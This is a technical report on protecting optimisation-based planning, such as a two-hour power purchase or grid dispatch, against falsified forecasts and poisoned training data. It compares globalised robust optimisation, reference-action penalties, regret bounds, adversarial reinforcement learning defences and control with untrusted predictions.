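Ordinary robust optimisation promises nothing outside its uncertainty set. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, treat the set U as the normal range of the data and also limit what happens beyond it. For a constraint a·z ≤ b, they require

a·z − b ≤ α·dist(a, U) for every possible a

The number α is the global sensitivity. One example is a communication network that should carry everyday traffic with normal delays and a sudden surge with longer but controlled delays, because building it to carry the surge without extra delay would cost too much. The resulting problem was originally called the comprehensive robust counterpart and is now called the globalised robust counterpart.

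If every a is possible, the requirement's infinitely many cases reduce to two manageable conditions: the constraint holds for all a in U, and ‖z‖\* ≤ α. These are sufficient because any a can be written as its nearest point a′ in U plus a remainder u. Since a′·z ≤ b, the violation is at most u·z, which is at most ‖u‖‖z‖\* and so at most α‖u‖. The second condition is also necessary, because the violation grows at the rate ‖z‖\* for very large errors in the worst direction. For a linear program with a box as its normal range and a suitable distance, the result is again a linear program.

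As an illustration, suppose the grid operator has 105 MW of capacity for 100 districts, each with a forecast load of 1 MW. If the operator insists on no overload for errors up to 0.2 MW per district, it can reconnect the equivalent of only 87.5 districts. With a normal range of ±0.05 MW and α = 100, measuring distance by the worst single district, it can reconnect all 100. If every true load is then 1.2 MW, 0.15 MW beyond the normal range, the overload is exactly 100 × 0.15 = 15 MW. The stricter plan has no overload in that case, but it is overloaded by 8.75 MW if every load reaches 1.3 MW.

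Ben-Tal and colleagues apply the same idea to the objective, and the narrowed range in the two-hour example follows from this. If the normal range contains only the received forecast and the sum norm measures the price error, the second condition limits the largest hourly purchase to α. Setting α = 7 limits each hour to 7 MWh, and because the total is 10 MWh, neither hour can fall below 3. A usual range of 3 to 7 MWh therefore guarantees that each euro of total price error adds at most €7 to the bill the plant expected, compared with up to €10 without the range.

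The soft version can also be derived. Ben-Tal and colleagues let the planner treat α as a variable and penalise it in the objective. Setting this penalty to 10 times the square of any excess of α over 7 gives exactly the squared penalty in the table above. With 24 hours the match is only partial, because α limits the largest purchase, while a range penalty adds up the distances for all the hours and can also penalise buying too little. This derivation is new in this report and does not come from the 2006 paper.

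The method also allows a separate sensitivity for each group of data. A planner could demand a low sensitivity to public weather data, which an attacker might access, and accept a higher sensitivity to data from meters on a protected network. Ding, Huang and Wang (2020), in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework*, replace the normal range of data with a normal set of probability distributions and report less conservative results on a portfolio problem. A later extension limits regret instead of cost.

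### Soft limits where a violation is dangerous

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2007), in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*, allow controlled violations only of soft constraints, which are undesirable but tolerable to break. A portfolio rule that incurs extra tax when broken, an example from Yan and colleagues, is soft in this sense because the penalty is a real cost of known size. Limits that keep a transformer from overloading or a car from braking too late are not soft, because no penalty weight properly measures the damage. If the weight is finite, an attacker can falsify the forecast to make the violation look worthwhile.

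A hard limit that depends on the forecast can leave the solver with no feasible plan when the forecast is false. A maximum current taken from the equipment's specification does not change when someone tampers with the load figures, so it can stay hard. It cannot make the problem infeasible as long as the other requirements are soft. The operator can then penalise unserved demand heavily and accept that an attack may leave some customers without power.

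If the dangerous limit has to be soft, the designer can start the penalty below it. In the two-hour example, a squared penalty with μ = 10 that starts at 7 MWh keeps purchases at or below 8 MWh as long as the forecast price gap is at most €20. The plant can rely on this only with an independent cap on the gap, because at €60 the same penalty allows purchases of 10 MWh.

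## Penalising departure from the actions that were optimal in training

A range penalty is zero everywhere inside the range, so a false forecast can move the plan from one end to the other at no charge. The reference-action penalty instead charges for every step away from a single action, z0. Its squared version is

minimise over z in Z: c̃·z + (λ/2)‖z − z0‖₂²

where λ is the penalty weight. Completing the square turns the objective into (λ/2)‖z − (z0 − c̃/λ)‖₂² plus a constant. The chosen action, z_λ, is therefore the permitted action nearest to the point z0 − c̃/λ. In effect, the optimiser starts at the reference action, takes a step that lowers the forecast cost and gets shorter as λ rises, and then goes to the nearest point of the feasible set. That last step is a projection, and it has exactly one answer if Z is closed and convex.

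Nobody appears to have published a test of this penalty on manipulated forecasts, so the experiments concern related penalties. The bounds below follow from standard facts about convex sets, and the plant's figures are illustrative.

### How far an attack can move the plan

Projecting two points onto a closed convex set never increases the distance between them. If tampering changes the forecast from ĉ to c̃, the point z0 − c̃/λ moves by ‖c̃ − ĉ‖₂/λ, so

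change in the action ≤ ‖c̃ − ĉ‖₂/λ

An undefended linear program has no limit of this kind, because a tiny change near a threshold can send the plan to another corner.

In the two-hour plant example, the true prices are (40, 60), an attacker reverses them, and the reference action is steady running, (5, 5).

| Rule | Plan after the attack | True cost | Plan with an honest forecast | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
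| No defence | (0, 10) | €600 | (10, 0) | €400 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 4 | (2.5, 7.5) | €550 | (7.5, 2.5) | €450 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 10 | (4, 6) | €520 | (6, 4) | €480 |
| Plain Euclidean penalty, weight above 14.1 | (5, 5) | €500 | (5, 5) | €500 |

The Euclidean distance between the false prices and the honest ones is 28.3. Under the limit, the plan can therefore move by at most 7.1 at λ = 4 and 2.8 at λ = 10, and the plans in the table move by exactly those distances.

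This limit holds whatever the attacker's goal. Suppose the attacker owns a generator and wants the plant to buy more power in the second hour. Reversing the forecast adds 10 MWh to that hour's purchase if the plant has no defence, but only 2 MWh at λ = 10. A bound on regret alone would not limit this attacker's profit, since the attacker's gain can be quite different from the plant's loss.

The limit depends on the feasible set Z being convex and on the attacker being unable to change it. A false forecast that enters the constraints changes Z itself. Z is not convex for a water electrolyser that must either idle or run at 26.25 per cent or more of its nominal load, so the chosen load can jump. The nearest permitted load switches from zero to 26.25 per cent as z0 − c̃/λ rises past 13.1 per cent.

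### A bound on regret

The squared penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so at any permitted z it exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖z − z_λ‖₂². Applying this to the truly best action z(c) gives

c̃·z_λ + (λ/2)‖z_λ − z0‖₂² + (λ/2)‖z(c) − z_λ‖₂² ≤ c̃·z(c) + (λ/2)‖z(c) − z0‖₂²

Replacing c̃ with c + e and dropping the second term on the left, which cannot be negative, leaves

regret ≤ e·[z(c) − z_λ] − (λ/2)‖z(c) − z_λ‖₂² + (λ/2)‖z(c) − z0‖₂²

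If the chosen and best actions are a distance t apart, the first two terms are at most ‖e‖₂t − (λ/2)t². This is largest at t = ‖e‖₂/λ, and so

regret ≤ ‖e‖₂²/(2λ) + (λ/2)‖z(c) − z0‖₂²

The first term limits the harm from the forecast error and shrinks as λ grows. The second limits the cost of holding the plan near z0 when the best action is elsewhere. They are equal when λ is ‖e‖₂ divided by ‖z(c) − z0‖₂, and the bound is then at its lowest:

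regret ≤ ‖e‖₂ · ‖z(c) − z0‖₂

Without a defence, the bound multiplies the error by the diameter of the feasible set. With the penalty, it multiplies the error by the distance from the best action to the reference action, which may be much shorter. For the two-hour plant, the diameter is 14.1 and the distance is 7.1, so the bound falls from €400 to €200.

The lowest bound for this plant is at λ = 4, where the actual regret is €150. At λ = 10 the bound rises to €290 but the regret falls to €120, so the weight with the lowest bound is not the best against every attack. Part of the gap between the bound and the regret comes from the term that the derivation dropped. Keeping it gives a tighter bound of (‖e‖₂ + λs)²/(4λ), where s is the distance from z(c) to z0. This bound is €245 at λ = 10, and for an unmanipulated forecast at λ = 4 it equals the €50 the plant loses. Choosing λ is a separate problem,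 because nobody knows e or z(c) in advance.

### Never worse than the reference action

The plain version of the penalty gives a different guarantee. Let the true parameter lie anywhere within ρ of the received forecast, and compare each action with z0 instead of looking at its total cost. The worst case is

max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of (c̃ + u)·(z − z0) = c̃·(z − z0) + ρ‖z − z0‖\*

Minimising the right-hand side is the same as minimising c̃·z + ρ‖z − z0‖\*, because c̃·z0 is constant. The right-hand side is zero at z = z0, so if z0 is a permitted action, the minimum is at most zero. If the forecast error is also within ρ, the chosen action costs no more than z0 at true prices.

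For the two-hour plant, shifting 1 MWh between the hours has a Euclidean length of 1.41 and saves €20 at the forecast prices, or €14.1 per unit of length. A weight above 14.1 keeps the plant at (5, 5), while any smaller weight lets it buy everything in the hour forecast to be cheaper. The guarantee against a full reversal requires a weight of ρ = 28.3, and the plant then leaves steady running only if the forecast price gap exceeds €40. An attacker with this budget can change the gap by at most €40, so when the forecast gap is larger than that, the hour that looks cheaper is cheaper. If an honest forecast shows prices of (25, 75), the plant buys everything in the first hour and pays €250 instead of €500. When the forecast gap is below €40, the plant stays at (5, 5) and gives up the saving.

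Comparing with z0 also makes the box of ±€20 useful, as minimising regret did, because an equal rise in both prices cancels out. Shifting 1 MWh could cost up to €40 more than forecast, so the plant stays at (5, 5).

The guarantee does not hold for errors larger than ρ, and the protection can fail abruptly. With ρ = 28.3, a false forecast of (80, 20), whose error has length 56.6, makes the plant buy everything in the second hour and pay €600. The squared penalty has no such threshold. Applying the curvature argument to z0 instead of z(c) shows that the plant pays at most ‖e‖₂²/(4λ) more than z0 would cost. For the reversed prices, this bound is €50 at λ = 4 and €20 at λ = 10, which equals the excess over €500 in the table. With the forecast of (80, 20) and λ = 10, the plant pays €560.

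Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, prove a guarantee of the same form for decisions made in sequence. A company already has a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and a model of how situations follow one another. The model's probabilities may be wrong by up to a stated amount, and the uncertainty set contains every model within that margin. They look for the policy that maximises the smallest improvement over the existing one across all models in the set. Keeping the existing policy gives an improvement of zero, so the best policy does no worse than the existing one as long as the true model is in the set.

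Comparing both policies under the same model matters. The usual test instead compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case. In one of their examples, the optimal policy is better by 1 under every model, but the usual test compares −9 with +10 and rejects it. The plant would have the same problem with an honest forecast of (20, 80) and possible errors of €20 per price. Buying everything in the first hour saves at least €100 compared with steady running, whatever the errors are. But it costs €400 in its worst case, while steady running costs €300 in its best case, so the test would keep the plant running steadily.

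Their problem is harder than the plant's. It is NP-hard in general, because the same errors affect both policies at every step. Their practical algorithm avoids this difficulty by assuming that the existing policy's consequences are known exactly, which is reasonable if that policy generated most of the data. The best policy may also have to randomise. In a small example, choosing between two actions by coin toss guarantees an improvement of ½, though neither action alone guarantees any. The plant doesn't need to randomise, because it can split its purchase between the hours.

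Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm on trading electricity with a battery, where the existing policy grouped ten price levels into three. Averaged over five runs, the algorithm improved on the existing policy more than the alternatives did in most cases. In a second test, on a simulated website, trusting the model could be much worse than keeping the existing policy when data were scarce. All the errors in these tests came from small samples. Their formula for the error limits assumes that nobody has tampered with the samples, so a planner who expects tampering has to add the attack budget to those limits.

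### Which past action should be the reference?

The simplest choice is the average of past optimal actions. If the feasible set is convex and has not changed, the average is feasible. It has the smallest mean squared distance to the past optima, so it minimises the second term in the regret bound, averaged over the training data.

However, the average optimal action need not be the cheapest fixed action. Suppose prices were (40, 60) on 70 per cent of past days and (60, 40) on the rest. The average optimal plan is (7, 3), which would have cost an average of €484 a day. The best plan at the average prices of (46, 54) is (10, 0), which would have cost €460. A planner who wants the strongest no-worse-than-z0 guarantee should choose (10, 0) as z0, while one who relies on the squared penalty's regret bound should choose (7, 3).

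The planner can also look up the training day whose weather, demand and other inputs most resemble today's, and penalise distance from the plan that was best on that day. Because conditions vary from day to day, that plan is usually closer to today's best action than any average of past optima. A third option is to keep a set of past optima and penalise only the distance to the nearest one.

The next table compares the three with λ = 10, true prices of (40, 60) and a reversed forecast. In this example, the most similar past day also had a cheaper first hour, and the past optima were split equally between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

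| Reference | Honest forecast | Only the forecast is false | Lookup inputs are false too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past optima, (5, 5) | €480 | €520 | €520 |
| Optimum of the most similar past day | €400 | €420 | €600 |
| Nearest of all past optima | €400 | €600 | €600 |

Penalising distance from the set of past optima gives no protection here. Both corners belong to the set, so the false forecast leads to a plan with a penalty of zero. The penalty can still stop plans unlike anything the plant has done before, but an attacker can cause harm without such a plan by making today look like a different sort of ordinary day.

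The similar-day reference does very well when the attacker replaces the forecast on its way to the optimiser but cannot alter the lookup. The reference then gives the optimiser a second source of information about today's prices, and the plant pays only €20 more than the lowest possible bill.

### When the reference action is wrong

An attacker who falsifies the weather data may change the forecast and the lookup together. The reference then flips to (0, 10), and the penalty holds the plant at the plan the attacker wanted. Raising λ doesn't help. The action is the projection of z0 − c̃/λ, so it can now move by up to

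‖c̃ − ĉ‖₂/λ + (distance that z0 moves)

and the second part doesn't shrink as λ grows. Averaging the optima of the ten most similar days would make the reference steadier, because replacing three of the ten could move it by at most three tenths of the diameter. A planner could also base the lookup on facts that nobody can falsify remotely, such as the season and the day of the week, though the match would be poorer.

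An attacker who poisons the training data can corrupt even a fixed reference. Suppose the plant has 100 past days, with 50 optima at each corner, and the attacker alters the price records so that 20 of the first-hour days look like second-hour days. The average of the optima moves from (5, 5) to (3, 7). With λ = 10 and an unmanipulated forecast, the plant pays €520 instead of €480. If the attacker also reverses the forecast, the plant pays €560 instead of €520.

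How far a false record can move the reference z0 depends on what is averaged. If z0 is the average of the optimal plans for 100 records, one false record can move it by at most one hundredth of the diameter, whatever its price. If z0 is instead the optimal plan for the average prices, one false record can move it much further. For example, when the average prices are (46, 54), a single first-hour price that is €1,000 too high raises the first average to €56 and changes z0 from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

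Kinsey, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, describe how to compute a poisoning attack aimed at decisions. The attacker may add a limited change to the input values of every training record and wants to spoil the decision in a chosen future case. The method works as follows:

1. It trains the forecaster on the altered records and computes the resulting decision.
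2. It works out how each alteration affects that decision, by differentiating through the steps of training and through the conditions that define the optimiser's solution.
3. It adjusts the alterations to make the decision worse for the victim, cuts them back to the permitted size, and starts again.

Attacks built against a two-stage forecaster also worked on a decision-focused one. One test used a matching problem built from 2,708 scientific papers and the citations among them. Without an attack, the decision-focused forecasters reached utilities between 2.65 and 4.59, and the two-stage ones between 2.37 and 2.90. Kinsey and colleagues think the decision-focused forecasters' higher starting utilities may explain why direct attacks seemed to hurt them more. Larger attack budgets often produced weaker attacks. A larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one does, so the search must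 have missed better attacks, and the results probably understate the danger.

These attacks change the recorded inputs but not the recorded outcomes. They would corrupt the forecaster and could mislead a lookup, but they would not change a fixed z0 computed from recorded prices. The plant therefore has some protection against poisoning if it keeps its price records separate from its weather records. That protection may not last, because Kinsey and colleagues note that the same method extends to altered outcomes.

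Using a neural network trained to reproduce past optimal decisions to supply the reference action z0 would bring back the weakness of the lookup, because the network's output depends on today's inputs. Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, also reports that a network trained this way performed worse, and overfitted more, than one trained directly on the quality of its decisions.

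A reference can become outdated even without an attacker. Suppose z0 = (10, 0) because the first hour used to be cheaper, but new solar farms have since brought prices to (60, 40). With an honest forecast and λ = 10, the plant chooses (9, 1) and pays €580, while the best plan costs €400. With (5, 5) as the reference, it would have paid €480. The feasible set can also change. If the plant now has to produce 12 MWh, (5, 5) is no longer permitted and the guarantee of never costing more than z0 no longer applies, although the stability and regret bounds still hold.

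Recomputing z0 from recent data accounts for changing conditions but makes poisoning easier. Twenty false records make up a fifth of a 100-day history but two thirds of a 30-day one. Steady running does not depend on any records, so it is a good reference for a plant like this, even though it is rarely the best plan on a given day.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Researchers there have studied penalties on changes in action for years, and some of their theory closely matches the derivations above. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves that adding a convex penalty on the policy is equivalent to planning against an adversary who chooses the reward but is penalised for changing it. The form of the penalty on the policy determines which changes the adversary can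 make. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives these changes for penalties on the divergence between a policy and a reference policy. The squared reference-action penalty has the same interpretation, with prices in place of rewards. Both papers concern the theory of false rewards, and neither tests a tampered forecast.

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) provide the closest experimental evidence in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*. They trained simulated robot arms on ten tasks in opposing pairs, such as opening and closing a window. An attacker then falsified what each robot observed to make it do the opposite task. The attacker could change each observed value by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which is within the range of attack rates that Kortmann and Cramer tried on their price forecaster.

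The defence penalises the difference between the robot's action probabilities at the true observation and at the worst falsified one. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma prove that the attacker's extra reward is at most proportional to the square root of a sum of these differences that gives early steps the most weight. They therefore compare a uniform penalty with one that fades over the course of a task. Like the stability limit for z_λ, the bound on the attacker's extra reward holds whatever the attacker's goal.

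On the window-closing attack, the strongest of six attack methods earned 4,505 points against an undefended robot and just over 480 against either penalty. It earned 4,270 against a robot trained against simulated attackers who try to lower its reward. Averaging the results for all ten attacks gives about 3,230 points without a defence, 765 with the uniform penalty and 1,280 with the fading one. Almost all the difference between the two penalties comes from the drawer-closing attack, which earned 4 points against the uniform penalty and 4,860 against the fading one, slightly more than with no defence.

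The protection also lowered performance when nobody attacked. The policies that the attackers imitated give a rough idea of the reward a robot can get on these tasks. Compared with that reward, the average when nobody attacked was about 23 per cent lower with the uniform penalty and 7 per cent lower with the fading one. The fading penalty improved performance without an attack by 28.2 per cent on average over the uniform one, and by 1 to 96.5 per cent on individual tasks.

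These results show that limiting how much actions respond to false inputs can stop an attacker from steering them. They are weaker evidence about a day-ahead schedule. The robots were penalised for departing from the action they would have taken on untampered inputs, but a plant that sees only a tampered forecast cannot compute that action. The robots also chose many actions in a row, whereas the plant commits to one plan. Yamabe and colleagues warn that their defence has no certified guarantee. The penalty on distance from z0 does have one when the feasible set is convex, because the optimisation problem itself limits how far the plan can move, regardless of how well training went.

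Newer theory supports the link between stable actions and limited losses. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) derives upper bounds on the performance lost under the worst attack. Each bound combines an existing training penalty with the divergence between the normal policy and the worst-case policy.

Losses can still be large when few attacks succeed, though. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, on a simulated motorway where an attacker chose when to strike, a policy trained with the RADIAL penalty method suffered the fewest successful attacks but had the largest drop in performance. The plain penalty has a similar weakness in the two-hour example, where errors up to ρ never leave the plant worse off than steady running but a larger error can raise the bill to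 €600. Anyone testing a reference-action penalty should therefore report the size of the worst losses as well as how often attacks succeed.

Designers can also apply a sensitivity penalty when the system chooses its action, without retraining it. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes the lowest and highest value each action could have under the possible falsifications, and penalises actions with a wide spread. The rule picks the action with the best worst case when the penalty's weight is zero, and the least sensitive action, regardless of performance, when the weight is very large. Similarly, a very large λ keeps the plant at z0 whatever the prices are.

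### Staying close to the training data

Optimisers that work with learned models have a related problem even without an attacker. If a model predicts how toxic a drug combination will be, the optimiser looks for combinations with low predicted toxicity, and some of these may lie where there is no data and the model is badly wrong. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, restrict the search to a trust region, the set of decisions for which they trust the model. Their basic region is the convex hull of the observed data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the observations. They also cluster the data to save computing time, and let the user enlarge the hull to allow some exploration. They applied the method to chemotherapy and to food aid planning for the World Food Programme, and report that the trust region added value in these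 studies.

A softer version is closer to the reference-action penalty. *Mixed-Integer Convex Nonlinear Optimization with Gradient-Boosted Trees Embedded* (2018) optimises over boosted trees, which are models that add up the predictions of many small decision trees, and includes in the objective a convex penalty on the distance between the proposed solution and the existing data. It shows planners that solvers can handle such a penalty even when the rest of the problem contains a complicated learned model and on-off decisions.

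The distance can weight some directions more than others. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) uses a convex hull but mentions an alternative, an ellipsoid centred on the current solution and shaped by the local spread of the data. A distance from the reference z0 shaped in this way would penalise departures less in directions where past plans varied a lot. The plant would keep more of its savings on days when the forecast is not manipulated, because it could still shift power between the hours that usually differ in price. An attacker could exploit the same freedom. In the two-hour example, past plans varied only along the line between the two corners, and the attack moves the plan along that line.

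Another approach changes the model instead of restricting the decision. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) trains a model not to overestimate the value of designs outside its training data, so the optimiser is less likely to choose them. The plain reference-action penalty has a comparable effect on costs, because c̃·z + ρ‖z − z0‖\* is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the bill that becomes more pessimistic with distance from z0. But a conservative model's pessimism comes from the training data and may not extend to a false input on the day of the decision.

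The same reservation applies to methods with formal guarantees. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) provides assurance that decisions will satisfy learned constraints, but states explicitly that this covers errors in the model, not randomness in the inputs.

All these methods assume that the model is more accurate near its data. That is sensible for drug combinations, where the prediction depends on the decision. But a price forecast for a small plant is the same whatever the plant decides to buy, so a false price is equally wrong for ordinary and unusual plans. Staying near z0 helps because the plant then shifts less of its purchase in response to the false price. A trust region drawn around all past plans may not limit this shift at all, just as a usual range that covers all the two-hour plant's past optima does not restrict it.

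## How strong the penalty should be, and what an attacker who knows it can do

Planners usually choose settings such as the penalty weight by cross-validation. They try several values on past records held out of training and keep the one with the lowest average cost. Chen, Sim and colleagues, in *Robust Actionable Prescriptive Analytics*, mention this as a way to set the target cost in robust satisficing, a method described below. Cross-validation works well against overfitting, but if nobody tampered with the records, any protection it gives against tampering is accidental.

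### Why clean data favour a weak penalty

Suppose a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that on the days when it forecasts c̃, the true prices average c̃. The average bill for a plan z on those days is c̃·z, which is what the optimiser minimises without a penalty. A penalty that changes the plan therefore cannot lower the average bill. With enough clean data, cross-validation will choose a penalty weight of zero, or one too small to matter. An uncalibrated forecaster may justify some penalty, but the best weight depends on its errors on clean data, not on what an attacker could do. This result is derived here for linear costs and is not a published finding.

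Experiments with robust optimisation support the same conclusion. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, a planner buys the cheapest mix of 50 items that meets a requirement, with randomly generated costs. The uncertainty sets that best balanced average and worst-case cost on new data were so small that they contained no training points, and their formal guarantee covered none of the costs that actually occurred.

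### How often must attacks happen?

In the two-hour plant example, the plant buys 10 MWh at true prices of (40, 60), and the attacker reverses the forecast. All figures for this plant below are illustrative derivations. If a rule chooses (5 + a, 5 − a) with an honest forecast, it chooses (5 − a, 5 + a) after the reversal. The bills are 500 − 20a and 500 + 20a euros, which always add up to €1,000, so every euro that a hedge saves under attack is a euro lost on a day without one. If attacks happen on a share q of days, the average bill is

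500 − 20a(1 − 2q)

The plant does best with no hedge (a = 5) when q is below one half, and with steady running when q is above one half. In the second case, doing the opposite of the forecast would be better still, but no penalty leads to that. A moderate hedge never gives the lowest average.

More generally, a defence lowers the average bill when the attack frequency exceeds

cost without an attack / (cost without an attack + saving under attack)

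The smaller attack (51, 49), which also costs an undefended plant €600, gives lower break-even frequencies than the full reversal. The reference action in the table is steady running, and the usual range is 3 to 7 MWh.

| Rule | Cost without an attack | Saving after (60, 40) | Break-even frequency | Saving after (51, 49) | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reference-action penalty, λ = 4 | €50 | €50 | 50% | €95 | 34% |
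| Squared reference-action penalty, λ = 10 | €80 | €80 | 50% | €98 | 45% |
| Squared range penalty, μ = 10 | €40 | €40 | 50% | €58 | 41% |
| Plain reference-action penalty, weight 10 | €0 | €0 | No effect | €100 | 0% |

The penalty in the last row costs nothing here only because the price gap is €20. It keeps the plant at (5, 5) whenever the forecast gap is below about €14, so it costs up to €71 on days with smaller gaps and no manipulation.

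Hedging is worthwhile at much lower attack frequencies if the damage grows faster than the loss. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the overspend, perhaps because the company has to borrow at rising rates. The best hedge is then a = 5 − 10q. With attacks on 10 per cent of days, the plant should buy 9 MWh instead of 10 in the hour that looks cheaper. Some hedging helps however rare attacks are, because the first few euros lost on a day without an attack do almost no damage.

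In an extreme case, a bill above €580 would bankrupt the company, which would cost another €5,000. A hard limit of 1 to 9 MWh per hour prevents this bankruptcy. The limit costs €20 on a day without an attack and saves €5,020 under attack, so it saves money on average if attacks happen more than about once in 250 days. A squared reference-action penalty with λ = 2.5 gives the same plans when the gap is €20, but an attacker can defeat it by exaggerating the gap.

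Erring in one direction can also cost more than erring in the other. If an extra megawatt of reserve costs a grid operator €50 a day and a missing megawatt costs €1,000, the reserve is worth buying when attacks make it necessary on more than 5 per cent of days.

All these calculations treat the frequency of attacks as fixed, but the attacker chooses it. A company that removes a defence because attacks are rare makes them more attractive. A planner with a worst-case goal can ignore the frequency. But the radius of an uncertainty set and the penalty weight that minimises the regret bound both depend on the size of the forecast error, which the planner may not know.

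### When nobody knows how large the attack will be

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (March 2026) avoids committing to one error size. For each size γ, it compares a plan's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost that any plan could achieve at that size. The difference is the plan's adversarial regret, A(z, γ). The method finds the plan with the smallest α such that

A(z, γ) ≤ α·φ(γ) for every γ in a chosen interval

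The planner chooses the function φ, which sets how fast the permitted regret grows with the error. A constant φ permits the same regret for errors of every size, while φ(γ) = (1 + γ)² permits much more when the forecast is badly wrong.

Often the planner has to check only two of these infinitely many conditions. With a linear cost and a limit on the norm of the error, a plan's worst-case cost is linear in γ, and the lowest achievable worst-case cost is concave in γ. The gap between them is therefore convex, so it is largest at one end of the interval. If φ is constant or concave, it is enough to check the smallest and the largest error.

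The result depends heavily on whether the method is applied to the total bill or to the extra cost over steady running. With a constant φ, Euclidean errors of up to 28.3 and the false forecast (60, 40), applying it to the total bill gives a plan of about (0.35, 9.65), and the plant pays €593, only €7 less than without a defence. This plan is within €7 of the best robust plan at every error size, but the best robust plan itself has a worst-case bill of €673, mostly because both prices could rise together. Applying the method to the extra cost gives (2.5, 7.5), and the plant pays €550. The plant is then guaranteed to pay at most €50 more than it would with steady running, and if the planner allows for errors twice as large, the plan moves only to (3.75, 6.25).

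In tests on the 50-item problem, the method balanced average and worst-case cost better than its rivals on normally distributed data. On data with occasional extreme costs, the versions that let regret grow fastest had higher worst-case costs than most rivals. The costs were random, so the tests do not show how the method performs against a deliberate attack. According to the paper, α may also turn out large, in which case no single plan does well at every error size.

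Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, starts from a bill the planner can accept. Given a target T, it finds the plan with the smallest rate α such that

c·z ≤ T + α‖c − c̃‖ for every possible c

For a linear cost, this means choosing the plan with the smallest dual norm among those that cost at most T at the forecast prices. With an honest forecast, a target of €440 and errors measured by Euclidean norm, the two-hour plant buys (8, 2), and its bill can exceed the target by at most €8.25 per unit of error. The undefended plan (10, 0) costs €400 at the forecast prices, and its worst-case bill rises by €10 per unit of error, so that bill is lower than the defended plan's for errors smaller than about 23.

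The manager chooses a target instead of an error size, which many managers would find easier to state. But this is not a new kind of protection. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* proves that, under common convexity conditions, there is always a satisficing plan that is also a robust plan for a particular radius. In this example, the radius is about €27.5. In the paper's experiments, satisficing performed nearly as well as the new method but was sensitive to the target. If the target comes from cross-validation on clean data, the earlier objection to tuning on such data still applies.

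### Algorithms with untrusted predictions

Computer scientists have developed algorithms that use predictions without assuming anything about their accuracy. They judge an algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible with hindsight. Consistency is the ratio when the predictions are perfect, and robustness is an upper limit on the ratio however bad the predictions are.

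Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, brought this approach to control. Their system has a state x_t, an action u_t and an unknown disturbance w_t:

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t

The cost adds up squared deviations of the state and squared actions. A standard controller without predictions sets u_t = −Kx_t, where K is a known matrix. With predictions of all future disturbances, the best action adds a correction v_t, which is linear in those predictions. Li and colleagues scale the correction by a trust parameter θ between 0 and 1:

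u_t = −Kx_t + θv_t

They prove that the competitive ratio is at most

1 + 2‖H‖ · min{θ²ε/OPT + (1 − θ)²/C, 1/C + θ²W/OPT}

Here ε measures the prediction errors, W measures the predictions themselves, OPT is the lowest possible cost, and H and C depend on the system. With accurate predictions, the first expression is small when θ is near 1. The second does not contain the error, but it grows with the size of the predictions. An attacker who could send arbitrarily large predictions could therefore make it useless. Li and colleagues assume a cap on the predictions, which a real controller would have to enforce.

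The trust parameter is closely related to the reference-action penalty. Consider a single step in which an operator chooses u to minimise (w + u)² + ru² and receives a prediction ŵ of w. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)u², with zero as the reference action, gives exactly the action of a controller with trust

θ = (1 + r)/(1 + r + λ/2)

The cost above the optimum is (w − θŵ)²/(1 + r). If an attacker reverses the prediction on a share q of days, the average is lowest at θ = 1 − 2q. Partial trust is therefore best at any attack frequency below one half, unlike in the linear two-hour example, because the cost curves upwards in the action. (This link is a derivation and does not come from the paper.)

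Nobody knows the right level of trust in advance, so Li and colleagues also give a self-tuning version. At each step, it uses the level that would have worked best so far, in effect by regressing past disturbances on past predictions. The bound no longer grows without limit as the error grows, but it has an extra term that increases with the square of how much the disturbances and predictions vary over time.

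An attacker can exploit that variation by first building up trust. Suppose the prediction is perfect for 99 days, and a controller that ignored it would lose 1 unit a day. On day 100, the disturbance is ten times as large and the attacker reverses the prediction. The self-tuned trust is 1, so the controller loses 400 units that day. A controller that ignored every prediction would have lost 199 units over all 100 days. These figures follow from the single-step formula.

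Li and colleagues tested self-tuning on a robot following an unknown path, on electric-car charging stations with battery storage, and on balancing a pole on a cart. In the robot and charging tests, it did nearly as well as the best fixed level of trust in the forecast at each level of error. In the pole test, it stayed among the best controllers. The errors were random. For the robot and charging tests, they reported the worst result from several random draws, which is a harsher test than an average but much milder than an optimised attack.

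*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear systems with constraints. The controller learns its confidence in the predictions from errors that it can measure only some steps later, when the true values arrive. The bound no longer contains the variation term, and Li reports that the method remained stable and beat standard controllers in simulations with adversarial prediction errors. Such a bound limits the total cost over a long run, so the cost on an occasional day can still be very high.

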